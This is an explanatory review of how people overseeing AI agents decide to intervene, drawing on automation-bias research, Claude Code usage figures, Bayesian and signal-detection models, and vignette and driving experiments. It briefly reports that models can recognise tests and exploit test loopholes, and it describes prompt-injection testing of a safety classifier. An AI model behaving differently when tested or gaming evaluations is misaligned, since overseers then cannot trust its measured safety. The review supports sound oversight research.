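# How human overseers respond to perceived and measured threat from AI systems

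## What are perceived threat, measured threat and intervention?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of AI systems by people, called overseers, who have the authority and the means to approve, check, interrupt or stop them. Much of the current interest concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a web browser, because an agent's mistake can delete files or send data to the wrong place. An overseer may decide to step in because of how dangerous they believe the system is or because of what it has actually done. The two often agree, so it is hard to tell which one prompted the decision.

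Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission to run `git reset --hard`, a command in the version-control program Git that returns a project's files to their last committed version and discards later changes. The developer has a belief about the agent, because a colleague has told her that agents of this kind are careless. She also has a record of its behavior, because she has approved about 300 of its commands this month and noticed no damage. The command itself is on her screen.

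Perceived threat is her judgement of how likely and how serious harm from the agent is. Measured threat is what tests, logs, alerts and recorded errors indicate about its harmful behaviour. Here, that evidence is the 300 commands and any test results that the agent's maker has published. Neither perceived nor measured threat determines the actual danger, which depends on whether she has committed her work. The command will do no harm if she has committed all of it, whatever her colleague thinks, but it will destroy any of the afternoon's work that is still uncommitted, despite the clean record.

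Measured threat is only an estimate of actual danger, partly because a sample can miss rare harm. If each command independently had a probability p of doing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n commands would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n. So 300 commands without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of about 1%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since 300 commands that read files are weak evidence about a command that overwrites them. And the log includes only the harm people noticed, so a command whose damage nobody spotted is logged as an approval without incident.

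Formal tests could also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because models can distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models do both more often than they did a year earlier.

### Where the overseer stands

An intervention is any act that checks, blocks, overrides, pauses or stops the system. An overseer's position determines which of these acts she can take.

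The developer in the example approves each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users before it ran commands or modified files. An overseer who is asked first can refuse, request something different, or check before she answers (`git status` would list her uncommitted changes), but she has to answer a great many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

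An overseer can instead let the agent start, watch it work, and intervene by interrupting, redirecting, taking over or stopping it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people move between approving actions beforehand and monitoring in this way. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Counting only approvals would therefore miss the supervision that experienced users still do by interrupting.

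The overseer can also set limits in advance by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands cannot reach anything important, or by writing rules that always deny or always allow certain actions. She uses her judgement only when she writes a rule, which then applies automatically. Such rules can loosen oversight as well as tighten it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. In August 2026 the company made an automated classifier the default reviewer on several of its plans. The classifier returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

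### Trust, reliance and the ways to be wrong

Most research on these questions comes from the study of automation and centres on trust. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means acting on the system's output, or letting the system act, without checking. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

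Calibration is how well an overseer's beliefs about a system match its performance. Lee and See add a separate requirement, resolution, which is how finely the overseer's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A developer could be right about an agent's average error rate and still not know which of its commands to check.

Perceived threat is not simply trust turned upside down. She might distrust an agent because it writes clumsy code, without fearing it at all, or expect good work from it while worrying about one rare and ruinous mistake. (Suspicion, which brings in the idea that someone or something may intend harm, is a different state again.)

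An overseer can err by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by intervening against an action that would have done no harm (a false alarm). This distinction draws heavily on Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 separated misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

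According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because designers ignored the base rate, which is how often the harmful event occurs. If one command in a thousand is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless commands, it will raise about ten false alerts for every real one. An overseer who learns to dismiss the false alerts is likely to dismiss the real one too.

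Studies of AI advice use a similar pair of terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These correspond only loosely to misses and false alarms, because wrong advice may be harmless, and an agent may do exactly what its user asked and still cause damage. An experiment in which people accept wrong answers is therefore evidence about misses only by analogy.

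Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants, even when other information contradicts it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, divides its experimental results into omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary signs. The developer would make an omission error if her tool normally marked risky commands in red but left this one unmarked, and she therefore never thought about her uncommitted work. She would make a commission error if the agent's message described the project as fully committed and she approved the command despite a list of changed files beside the message. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same division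 and also discusses a military case in which bias against the automation caused the harm.

### How researchers record each quantity

Researchers mostly measure trust and other beliefs with questionnaires. Participants typically rate, on a numbered scale, how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I trust the system." Some studies instead have participants estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of cases the system gets right, which researchers can compare with the true figure. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers very often write their own questions, and they warn against using unvalidated scales. Questionnaires also interrupt the task, so most studies use them rarely and can miss changes in between.

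Perceived threat is less well measured than trust. Kohn and colleagues matched the parts of a standard model of trust to the available measures, but they listed no measure for perceived risk and treated it as part of the experimental situation instead. An estimate of reliability can't substitute for a measure of perceived risk, because it leaves out how bad an error would be.

Interventions are easier to record but harder to interpret. Kohn and colleagues list nine kinds of behavioural measure, including how often people comply with a recommendation, take over control, or verify what the system did. Researchers also infer trust from a fast decision about a recommendation and from a slow reaction to an unexpected event, on the theory that the slow person had stopped paying attention. The evidence for reaction times as a measure of trust is mixed.

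Logs from working products have the same problem. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Fear of harm was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented damage. An interruption is an intervention, but it is weak evidence that the overseer felt threatened.

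An approval rate does not show which actions were harmful. Users who approve 97% of prompts could be refusing only the dangerous 3%, or refusing at random. To distinguish these cases, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, a miss rate of about 86%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than the developer in the example, and Anthropic used the result to support a change to its own product. The published account does not report a false-alarm rate for the same testers or any measure of what they believed about the agent.

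Measured threat comes from error counts and tests, which need to be interpreted with the same care. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. With the automated classifier switched on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 72 and the bound is closer to 4%. Even that bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

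### Why an answer cannot stand in for an act

Researchers cannot reliably infer what overseers will do from how much they say they trust a system. Skitka's first experiment illustrates this problem. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

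Yet when asked afterwards, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when the true figure was 94%. A researcher who had collected only these answers would have concluded that the students trusted the aid too little, and predicted that they would check it too much. In practice, they relied on it too much. Relying on it was still reasonable overall, since the students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events (about 89, against 84 for those without it).

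Other work supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, describes students who call AI terrible at mathematics but use it heavily because nobody else is available at two in the morning. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists several experiments in which questionnaires and behaviour disagreed. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a study that found a strong relationship between questionnaire answers and behaviour, and *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* says the correlation is generally positive but varies widely in strength. Questionnaire answers and behaviour are therefore related, but too loosely to support a prediction about a particular overseer and a particular command.

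Workload partly explains why trust and reliance are only loosely linked. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may rely on a system because they have no attention to spare, and that people rely more on themselves when the stakes are high. Trust also can't be inferred from reliance alone. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people's recorded behaviour may be identical when they rely on a system, even if only one of them thinks it trustworthy. The developer who approves the reset may have confidence in the agent, or she may be short of time.

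This limits what ordinary usage data can show about how much people's beliefs affect their behaviour. The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users could reflect growing trust, a long record of good performance, a preference for fewer prompts, or the departure of users who had bad experiences. Belief and behaviour change together in such data because people form their beliefs partly by watching the system.

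To show that belief outweighs behaviour, an experiment has to vary them separately. Its designers might tell half the overseers that an agent is dangerous and the other half that it is safe. Regardless of what each person heard, they would then assign an agent that proposes harmful commands either often or seldom. They could measure the description's effect on interventions by comparing people who supervised the same agent, and the effect of the agent's behaviour by comparing people who heard the same description. They could also use a questionnaire to check that the description changed what people believed.

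A frightening enough warning will outweigh a trivial difference in error rates, so the designers need a rule for how much weight each should get, such as Bayes' rule for combining prior belief with evidence. They also need to know which commands were harmful. A warning that makes overseers refuse more commands of every kind will reduce misses but increase false alarms, and the designers cannot tell this from better judgement by counting refusals alone.

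## When is it right to act on belief rather than on observed behaviour?

An overseer who wants to keep her expected losses low has to compare two costs. Suppose she puts the probability that an action is harmful at p. If she intervenes, she pays the cost of a false alarm, C_false, whenever the action was harmless, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. If she lets the action run, she pays the cost of a miss, C_miss, whenever it was harmful, so her expected loss is p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when

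p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

When a coding agent asks to run `git reset --hard`, the developer might lose five minutes by refusing a harmless reset, or four hours of work by approving a harmful one. A miss is then roughly 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so she should refuse if she thinks the chance of harm is above 1/51, or about 2%. That means refusing some commands she thinks are very probably fine. If every command she refused were right at that threshold, about 50 refusals would be needless for each one that prevented harm, so a long list of needless refusals is not in itself a sign of bad judgement.

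The rule assumes that intervening prevents the harm completely, and that she knows how much she would lose from intervening and from the harm. It also assumes she can only approve or refuse, but she could first run `git status` to look for uncommitted changes. If that takes ten seconds and settles the question, it is worth doing whenever p exceeds ten seconds divided by four hours, or about 0.07%. Quick checks like this make her exact belief about the agent matter much less.

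### Two beliefs and one warning sign

Bayes' rule describes how p should change with evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are what the overseer believed before she saw the evidence, and the posterior odds are what she should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless.

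Suppose the agent's message contains a warning sign that is five times as likely to appear when the command is harmful as when it is harmless. One overseer starts with a 1% prior probability of harm, or odds of 1 to 99. The sign raises her odds to 5 to 99, or 4.8%, which is above the 2% threshold, so she intervenes. A second overseer starts with a prior of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The same sign raises his odds to 5 to 999, or 0.5%, so he approves. To reach the threshold, he would have needed a sign about 20 times as likely under harm, while she needed one only about twice as likely.

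Both overseers reasoned correctly. They responded differently to the same behaviour because they held different beliefs, which doesn't prove that either of them is biased. A critic would have to show that one of the priors was unwarranted, or that an overseer updated a prior wrongly or misjudged the consequences.

Whether a prior is warranted depends partly on how much evidence supports it. Suppose two overseers both expect 5% of an agent's commands to do harm, but one has seen 1 harmful command in 20 and the other has seen 20 in 400. Both then watch 60 harmless commands. If they add the new commands to the old ones, the first now estimates 1 in 80, or 1.3%, and the second 20 in 460, or 4.3%. If the threshold for intervening is 2%, the first should stop intervening and the second should continue. The second overseer's belief summarises the behaviour she observed across all 460 commands, though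 to a bystander who saw only the last 60 she would seem to be ignoring the agent's good behaviour. Adding the old and new commands together is only valid if they come from the same kind of agent doing the same kind of work. If the developer has since replaced the underlying model, the 400 old commands should count for less.

### What a clean record is worth

By the 3/n rule from the previous section, 300 independent commands without harm put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the harm rate. To bring this bound below her threshold from the record alone, an overseer needs about 3 × (1 + C_miss/C_false) harmless commands. If C_miss/C_false is 50, she needs about 150, so the developer's 300 are enough for her to approve an ordinary command even on this cautious reading. But if she takes the 1% bound as her prior, the fivefold warning sign brings her to 4.8% again, which is above her threshold of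 about 2%, so the record is not enough for her to ignore the sign.

The bound is not her best guess of the true rate, though. The chance of 300 clean commands in a row is 74% if the true rate is 0.1%, and 5% if it is 1%. An overseer who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about 15 to 1. The record therefore supports the more relaxed overseer in the example, but does not prove him right. The bound is invalid if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

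When a miss would be extremely harmful, an overseer can't practically observe enough clean runs to rely on the record alone. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, she needs about three million. Until then she has to rely on other grounds for belief, such as what the system has access to and how similar systems have behaved. The same reasoning could support a laboratory's precautionary pause before anyone has recorded any harm. It could also support stopping almost anything, since an overseer can always imagine a worse outcome and so lower her threshold. I think this is a good objection to careless estimates of C_miss, but it doesn't refute the rule, because C_false has to include everything lost by stopping useful work, which may be a great deal for a long pause.

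### Measuring the weight of belief

Researchers who want to know whether people give belief too much weight can take logarithms of Bayes' rule, which turns the product into a sum, and then let each part have its own weight:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio.

If a is the weight a person gives to prior belief and b is the weight they give to observed behaviour, someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. Belief outweighs behaviour when a exceeds b. This makes the question in the title testable if researchers record what people believed beforehand and know how strong the evidence was.

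Too much weight on belief can make some overseers more fearful, but it can make an overseer with a reassuring prior miss threats. Suppose the overseer with a prior of 1% weights it fully (a = 1) but barely responds to evidence (b = 0.2). The fivefold sign now raises her estimate only to 1.4%, and she lets the command through.

Equal weights don't guarantee good judgement either. If a and b are both 0.5, the same overseer's estimate is 18% rather than 4.8%, because halving the weight on a belief that harm is rare moves her estimate towards even odds. She would intervene in many cases where she shouldn't. A study that reported only whether a was larger than b would not reveal this error.

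Economists have estimated these weights in laboratory tasks unrelated to AI. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) asked participants to play a manager judging whether a project was a success. Participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, whose share of white squares was the prior probability of success. They then saw the result of a computer test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and the experimenters paid them for answers close to the correct probability. The grid appeared for a quarter of a second in one condition and for up to 30 seconds in the other, long enough to count the squares.

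With the longer view, participants were more confident in their priors and gave them more weight and the test result less. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this, because two people with the same average estimate of the prior should reach the same average answer after a single test result, even if one is less sure of the prior. The case of the 20 and 400 commands is different because the overseers there were learning the harm rate itself from a series of outcomes. The result suggests that an overseer who feels sure about an agent may discount a warning sign more than she should, though practice could explain some of the change because every participant did the short-view tasks first.

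*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) fits a similar equation to data from another experiment and reports a weight of 0.68 on the prior and 2.20 on the evidence. Those participants neglected their priors and overreacted to what they saw. An overseer with the same weights would go from 1% to 60% after one fivefold warning sign. Because the estimates differ so much, people are unlikely to have a fixed tendency to favour belief or evidence. The weights seem to depend on the task, so they would have to be measured separately for people supervising AI systems.

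### Sensitivity and criterion

Most oversight studies record whether people intervened, but not what they believed beforehand. If researchers know which actions were harmful, they can still use signal detection theory to separate an overseer's sensitivity (how well she can tell harmful actions from harmless ones) from her criterion (how strong her impression of danger has to be before she intervenes).

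In the standard model every action gives the overseer some impression of danger. The impressions vary, but harmful actions produce stronger ones on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers calculate both quantities from the share of harmful actions that she stops (H) and the share of harmless actions that she stops (F):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

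c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that she is readier to intervene.

An overseer with sensitivity d′ = 2 and criterion c = 0 stops 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones. If a frightening description of the agent lowers her criterion by half a standard deviation, she stops 93% of harmful actions but 31% of harmless ones. If training instead raises her sensitivity to 3 and leaves her criterion at 0, she stops the same 93% but only 7% of harmless actions. Someone who counted only the harmful actions she stopped would think the frightening description worked as well as the training.

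Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people whose job is to detect errors in AI output. They argue that oversight works only if people detect errors reliably. Features of the task, the system and the person can, they argue, affect either sensitivity or response bias, which is the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives. They also apply the framework to unfair outputs, where researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits and misses. The same difficulty arises with AI agents whenever people disagree about what counts as harm. The paper provides a way to analyse oversight but does not establish how large either effect is in practice.

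The criterion should take into account how often the overseer believes harm occurs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the criterion as a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and the best threshold is the one that maximises expected payoff. In the running example, that threshold is the odds against harm divided by 50, which gives the earlier figures of about 2 and 20. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that a person working with an automated alert should use two criteria, intervening more readily when the alert sounds and less readily when it doesn't.

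The following table compares two overseers who are equally perceptive (d′ = 2) and who each choose the best criterion for what they believe the harm rate to be. Losses are per 1,000 commands, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50.

| Believed harm rate | Harmful commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped | Cost if the true rate is 1% | Cost if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
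| 1% | 74% | 9% | 217 | 103 |
| 0.1% | 31% | 0.6% | 351 | 41 |

Both overseers do better when their beliefs are correct. The worried one stops more than twice as many harmful commands, but if the true rate of harmful commands is 0.1%, she costs her employer about two and a half times as much as her relaxed colleague. Even with the best available criterion, an overseer misses a quarter of harmful commands when the true rate is 1%. Reducing misses without causing more false alarms requires better sensitivity, which usually means better information about each command.

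*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides some evidence that an AI system can shift people's criterion while leaving their sensitivity much the same. In the study, 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. A control group worked alone, some participants received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's, depending on the design, while the criterion of those who explored without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group's. Participants who knew more about the task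 had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion.

A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching a mistake by the AI, so the lower criterion reflects a greater readiness to say yes rather than to intervene. The same shift would produce more misses in a system where "yes" means approving a command, and more false alarms in one where it means reporting a problem.

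### Drivers who knew the odds

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the decision rule itself. The study used simulated driving to examine whether drivers respond sensibly to an automated car that offers advice but leaves the decision to them. The researchers first asked 315 people to rate the outcomes of following or ignoring the car's advice from −10 to 10, assuming that the advice was correct. The three tasks were avoiding a collision, overtaking and choosing a route.

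The model combines these ratings with the car's accuracy. If the advice is right with probability p, the value of a choice is p times its rating when the advice is right plus (1 − p) times its rating when the advice is wrong. The "actual achieved gain" is the sum of these values for the choices a driver made. The "optimal perceived gain" is the highest total that any set of choices could have reached. Both measures depend on what people say they value, so a driver can score well without avoiding any real collisions.

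The ratings for the collision task imply an intervention threshold, although Zhang and colleagues don't calculate one. Participants rated avoiding a real hazard at 5.57 and failing to avoid it at −3.96, a difference of 9.53. When there was no hazard, they rated driving on at 2.77 and avoiding needlessly at 0.25, a difference of 2.52. Intervening therefore has the higher expected rating when the probability of a hazard is above 2.52 / (2.52 + 9.53), or about 21%. That is surprisingly high for a possible car crash, perhaps because the rating scale stops at −10 and nobody actually faced the hazard.

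In the second study, 54 drivers each made 36 decisions in a simulator. Before each trial the car stated its accuracy as 60%, 90% or 99%, and after the advice the driver pressed a key with no time limit. A driver told "do not avoid" by a car with 60% accuracy should avoid anyway, because the 40% chance that the advice is wrong exceeds the 21% threshold. At 90% or 99% the driver should follow the advice. The drivers' choices shifted roughly as they should. As the stated accuracy rose, they followed the advice more often and, in the collision task, chose the cautious option less often. On average, their gain was 15.4% below the optimum.

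Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that drivers with enough time decide rationally, but that seems slightly too favourable. Drivers followed the advice less often than they were told it was correct, even when its stated accuracy was 90%. At that accuracy, according to the model, a rational driver in the collision task would follow it every time. Drivers may have distrusted the stated accuracy, or felt they should occasionally disagree with a car that was sometimes wrong.

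Time pressure made drivers' decisions worse. In the third study, another 54 drivers were told that the car was 90% accurate and had 2.5, 1.5 or 0.5 seconds to respond. The gap between achieved and optimal gain was 24.4%, 38.4% and 48.8% respectively. With less time, drivers followed the advice more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two. One driver described simply pressing whatever they heard. In a small follow-up, eight participants achieved 79% of the optimal gain when beeps preceded the decisions that had gone badly in earlier studies, and 29% without beeps.

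These studies show how people respond to a stated accuracy, but they can't show how people weigh it against experience, because the simulator never showed drivers whether a decision had led to a collision. The model also leaves out the base rate. It treats 90% accuracy as a 90% chance that any given piece of advice is right, which is reasonable in an experiment where the car advised each option equally often. On a real road, if only 1% of junctions held a hazard and the car was wrong about 10% of junctions of either kind, its advice to avoid would be right about 8% of the time, and by their own ratings the drivers should ignore it.

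## Does what people are told about a system change how they supervise it?

Zhang and colleagues told their drivers exactly how accurate the car was. An overseer may instead hear only that a system is autonomous, well tested or manipulative. Researchers have tested the effect of such descriptions by changing them while keeping the system the same.

### Descriptions that make AI seem threatening

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) compared autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) with sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), two ideas that stories about AI often conflate. After three pilot studies with 374 people, they ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants read a short description of an imaginary AI assistant called Corion.

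In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. One day it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, set aside its calculations and read about wind. In the non-autonomous version, it could not turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Other participants read either that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze or that it felt nothing. Everyone then read the same account of Corion's day at work and rated, from 1 to 7, statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people."

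In the first experiment (254 people), the autonomous description raised these ratings of harm by 0.28 standard deviations. In the second (256 people), the sentient description raised them by 0.32. But readers of the sentient description also saw Corion as much more autonomous, which could explain their higher ratings. The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, therefore described both qualities to everyone, in all four combinations. In both experiments, autonomy raised perceived harm and sentience had no significant effect. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy is more threatening than sentience.

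However, the effect of autonomy is small. The reported test statistics imply differences of about 0.24 standard deviations in the third experiment and 0.11 in the fourth and largest experiment. With a difference of 0.11, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 53% of the time. The implied difference for sentience in the fourth experiment is about 0.06 standard deviations, only slightly smaller than the difference for autonomy.

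In the first experiment, people who read the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, against 12 for the others. They believed the description but became only slightly more worried about AI, so disbelief can't explain the weak effect. The effect may be weak because the questions were about robots and AIs in general. A reader might find Corion alarming without changing her view of AI as a whole, in which case the experiments understate the effect on perceived threat from Corion itself.

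The vignette experiments measured participants' reactions but gave them no chance to refuse Corion permission to do something, check its work or turn it off. The measure closest to action was support for bans on advanced AI, and describing Corion as autonomous had no significant effect on that support in any of the three experiments that tested this.

### A warning before the drive

In *Introduction Matters* (2018), Körber, Baseler and Bengler measured how 40 people behaved in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes needed the driver to take over. One group received an introduction meant to promote trust in the car, and the other received one meant to lower it. Everyone then took the same 17-minute motorway drive, with another task to do. Taking over was optional in two situations, and in a third it was the only way to avoid a collision.

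Six people in the trust-promoted group crashed, compared with none in the trust-lowered group. If each group had 20 members, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. On average, the trust-promoted group also took 1.15 seconds longer to take over in the emergency and came 0.93 seconds closer to a collision. They had spent less of the drive looking at the road and more on the other task.

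The effect is large and the intervention mattered, but the two introductions, which the simulator company FAAC describes in *Driver Research*, differed in more than their wording. The trust-lowered group read that a take-over was possible at any time, and the trust-promoted group read that it was possible but unlikely. The trust-lowered group's video also had an extra scene in which a driver took over. Then, in a practice drive of about two minutes, the trust-lowered group had to take control at short notice to avoid hitting a disabled vehicle, while the other group practised taking over on an empty road.

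The trust-lowered group had therefore both received a warning and rehearsed something very like the emergency, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In the running example, the warning is like the developer reading that coding agents sometimes destroy work, and the rehearsal is like her stopping one from doing so in a training exercise. The exercise would teach her how to intervene and let her see the problem herself, as well as leading her to believe it can happen.

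It is also unclear whether the warning caused more needless take-overs, because accounts of the two situations where taking over was optional conflict. In the study's abstract, the trust-promoted group had higher odds of overruling the car, by a factor of 3.65 in one situation and 5 in the other. FAAC reports that the trust-lowered group took control more often. FAAC's version fits the rest of the results better, but it is a secondhand summary and therefore weak grounds for rejecting the abstract's account.

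Drivers who look up more often have better information, so the time spent watching the road suggests that the introductory warning may have raised their sensitivity rather than just lowering their criterion. The same could be true of a developer who responds to a warning by reading each command properly rather than by refusing more of them.

### Tested or still in training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, changed much less. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds an adviser then made a suggestion, and the participant could keep or change their answer.

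Horowitz and Kahn told participants that their adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that it either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. They randomised separately whether the adviser's suggestion was right, so advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than those described as still in training. Any difference in how participants treated the two therefore came from the description.

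People changed their answers in 23% of rounds with an adviser. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points, and the same description of a human analyst raised it by 1.6. Making the identification harder raised it by 3.5 points for the AI adviser, about twice as much. These figures probably understate how much the advice influenced people, because the adviser would often have agreed with their first answer. Even so, the description of testing had little effect. It was one sentence long, and participants had no way to check it during the task.

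What participants were told about the AI had more effect on those who were good at the task. Participants who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers about 20% of the time for an AI described as tested and 16% for one described as still in training. Those who had done badly in practice responded to both at about the same rate. Perhaps people who can't do a task themselves accept any help available, while those who can are more selective. If that carries over to oversight, a warning about an agent's reliability may have the least effect on the people least able to check its work.

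General attitudes to AI had a similar influence. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' attitudes using seven statements; 43% agreed that AI is dangerous and 36% that it is sinister. The description of the AI's testing made little difference among people with below-average trust, but substantially more among those with above-average trust. People who already distrust AI may not be much reassured to hear that it has been tested. But the index mixes fear with interest and excitement, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perceived threat.

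#### How knowledge of AI related to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what participants already knew. They combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI, and experience using AI or programming into one index of background. They predicted that people with the least background would avoid AI advice, those with a little would rely on it too much, and those with the most would fall in between. The second prediction draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it.

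The results roughly followed this curve. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% for people in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most background. With familiarity alone, it rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, before falling to 22%.

The estimate for experts, at the top end of the curve, deserves caution because it rests on rather few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest observed score was 0.86, and only 25 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Participants with more background in AI may also have differed in other ways, since researchers cannot assign people that background, although Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for several differences, such as age and education.

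Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, since half of the advice was good. It is more useful to know whether the changes were for the better. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one on correct advice, and from right to wrong on incorrect advice. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes for the better rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Someone changing answers at random would score about 50% if right and wrong first answers were equally common. So those who knew more about AI seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which neither description of the adviser could help them do.

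### Warnings that people do not believe

A warning can act through perceived threat only if it changes what the overseer believes. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues tested warnings about a system's motives in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023). According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, a third read that it had no motives, a third that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them.

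People believed the caring and neutral descriptions more often than the warning. According to MIT News, 88% of the caring group and 79% of the neutral group believed what they had read, compared with 44% of the group that received the warning. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives a figure of 24% for people who had read that the chatbot would manipulate them, in a passage about the version built on GPT-3. The two figures may cover different sets of participants. By either figure, most people who read the warning decided after talking to the chatbot that it was not trying to deceive them.

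About half the participants used the GPT-3 version. The rest used ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, grouped by the description that participants had read.

| Rating | GPT-3: manipulative | GPT-3: no motives | GPT-3: caring | ELIZA: manipulative | ELIZA: no motives | ELIZA: caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.81 | 4.59 | 5.13 | 2.02 | 1.88 | 1.83 |
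| Gave effective advice | 3.58 | 3.65 | 4.52 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Generally helpful | 4.50 | 4.24 | 4.96 | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| Would recommend | 3.83 | 3.89 | 4.83 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.30 |

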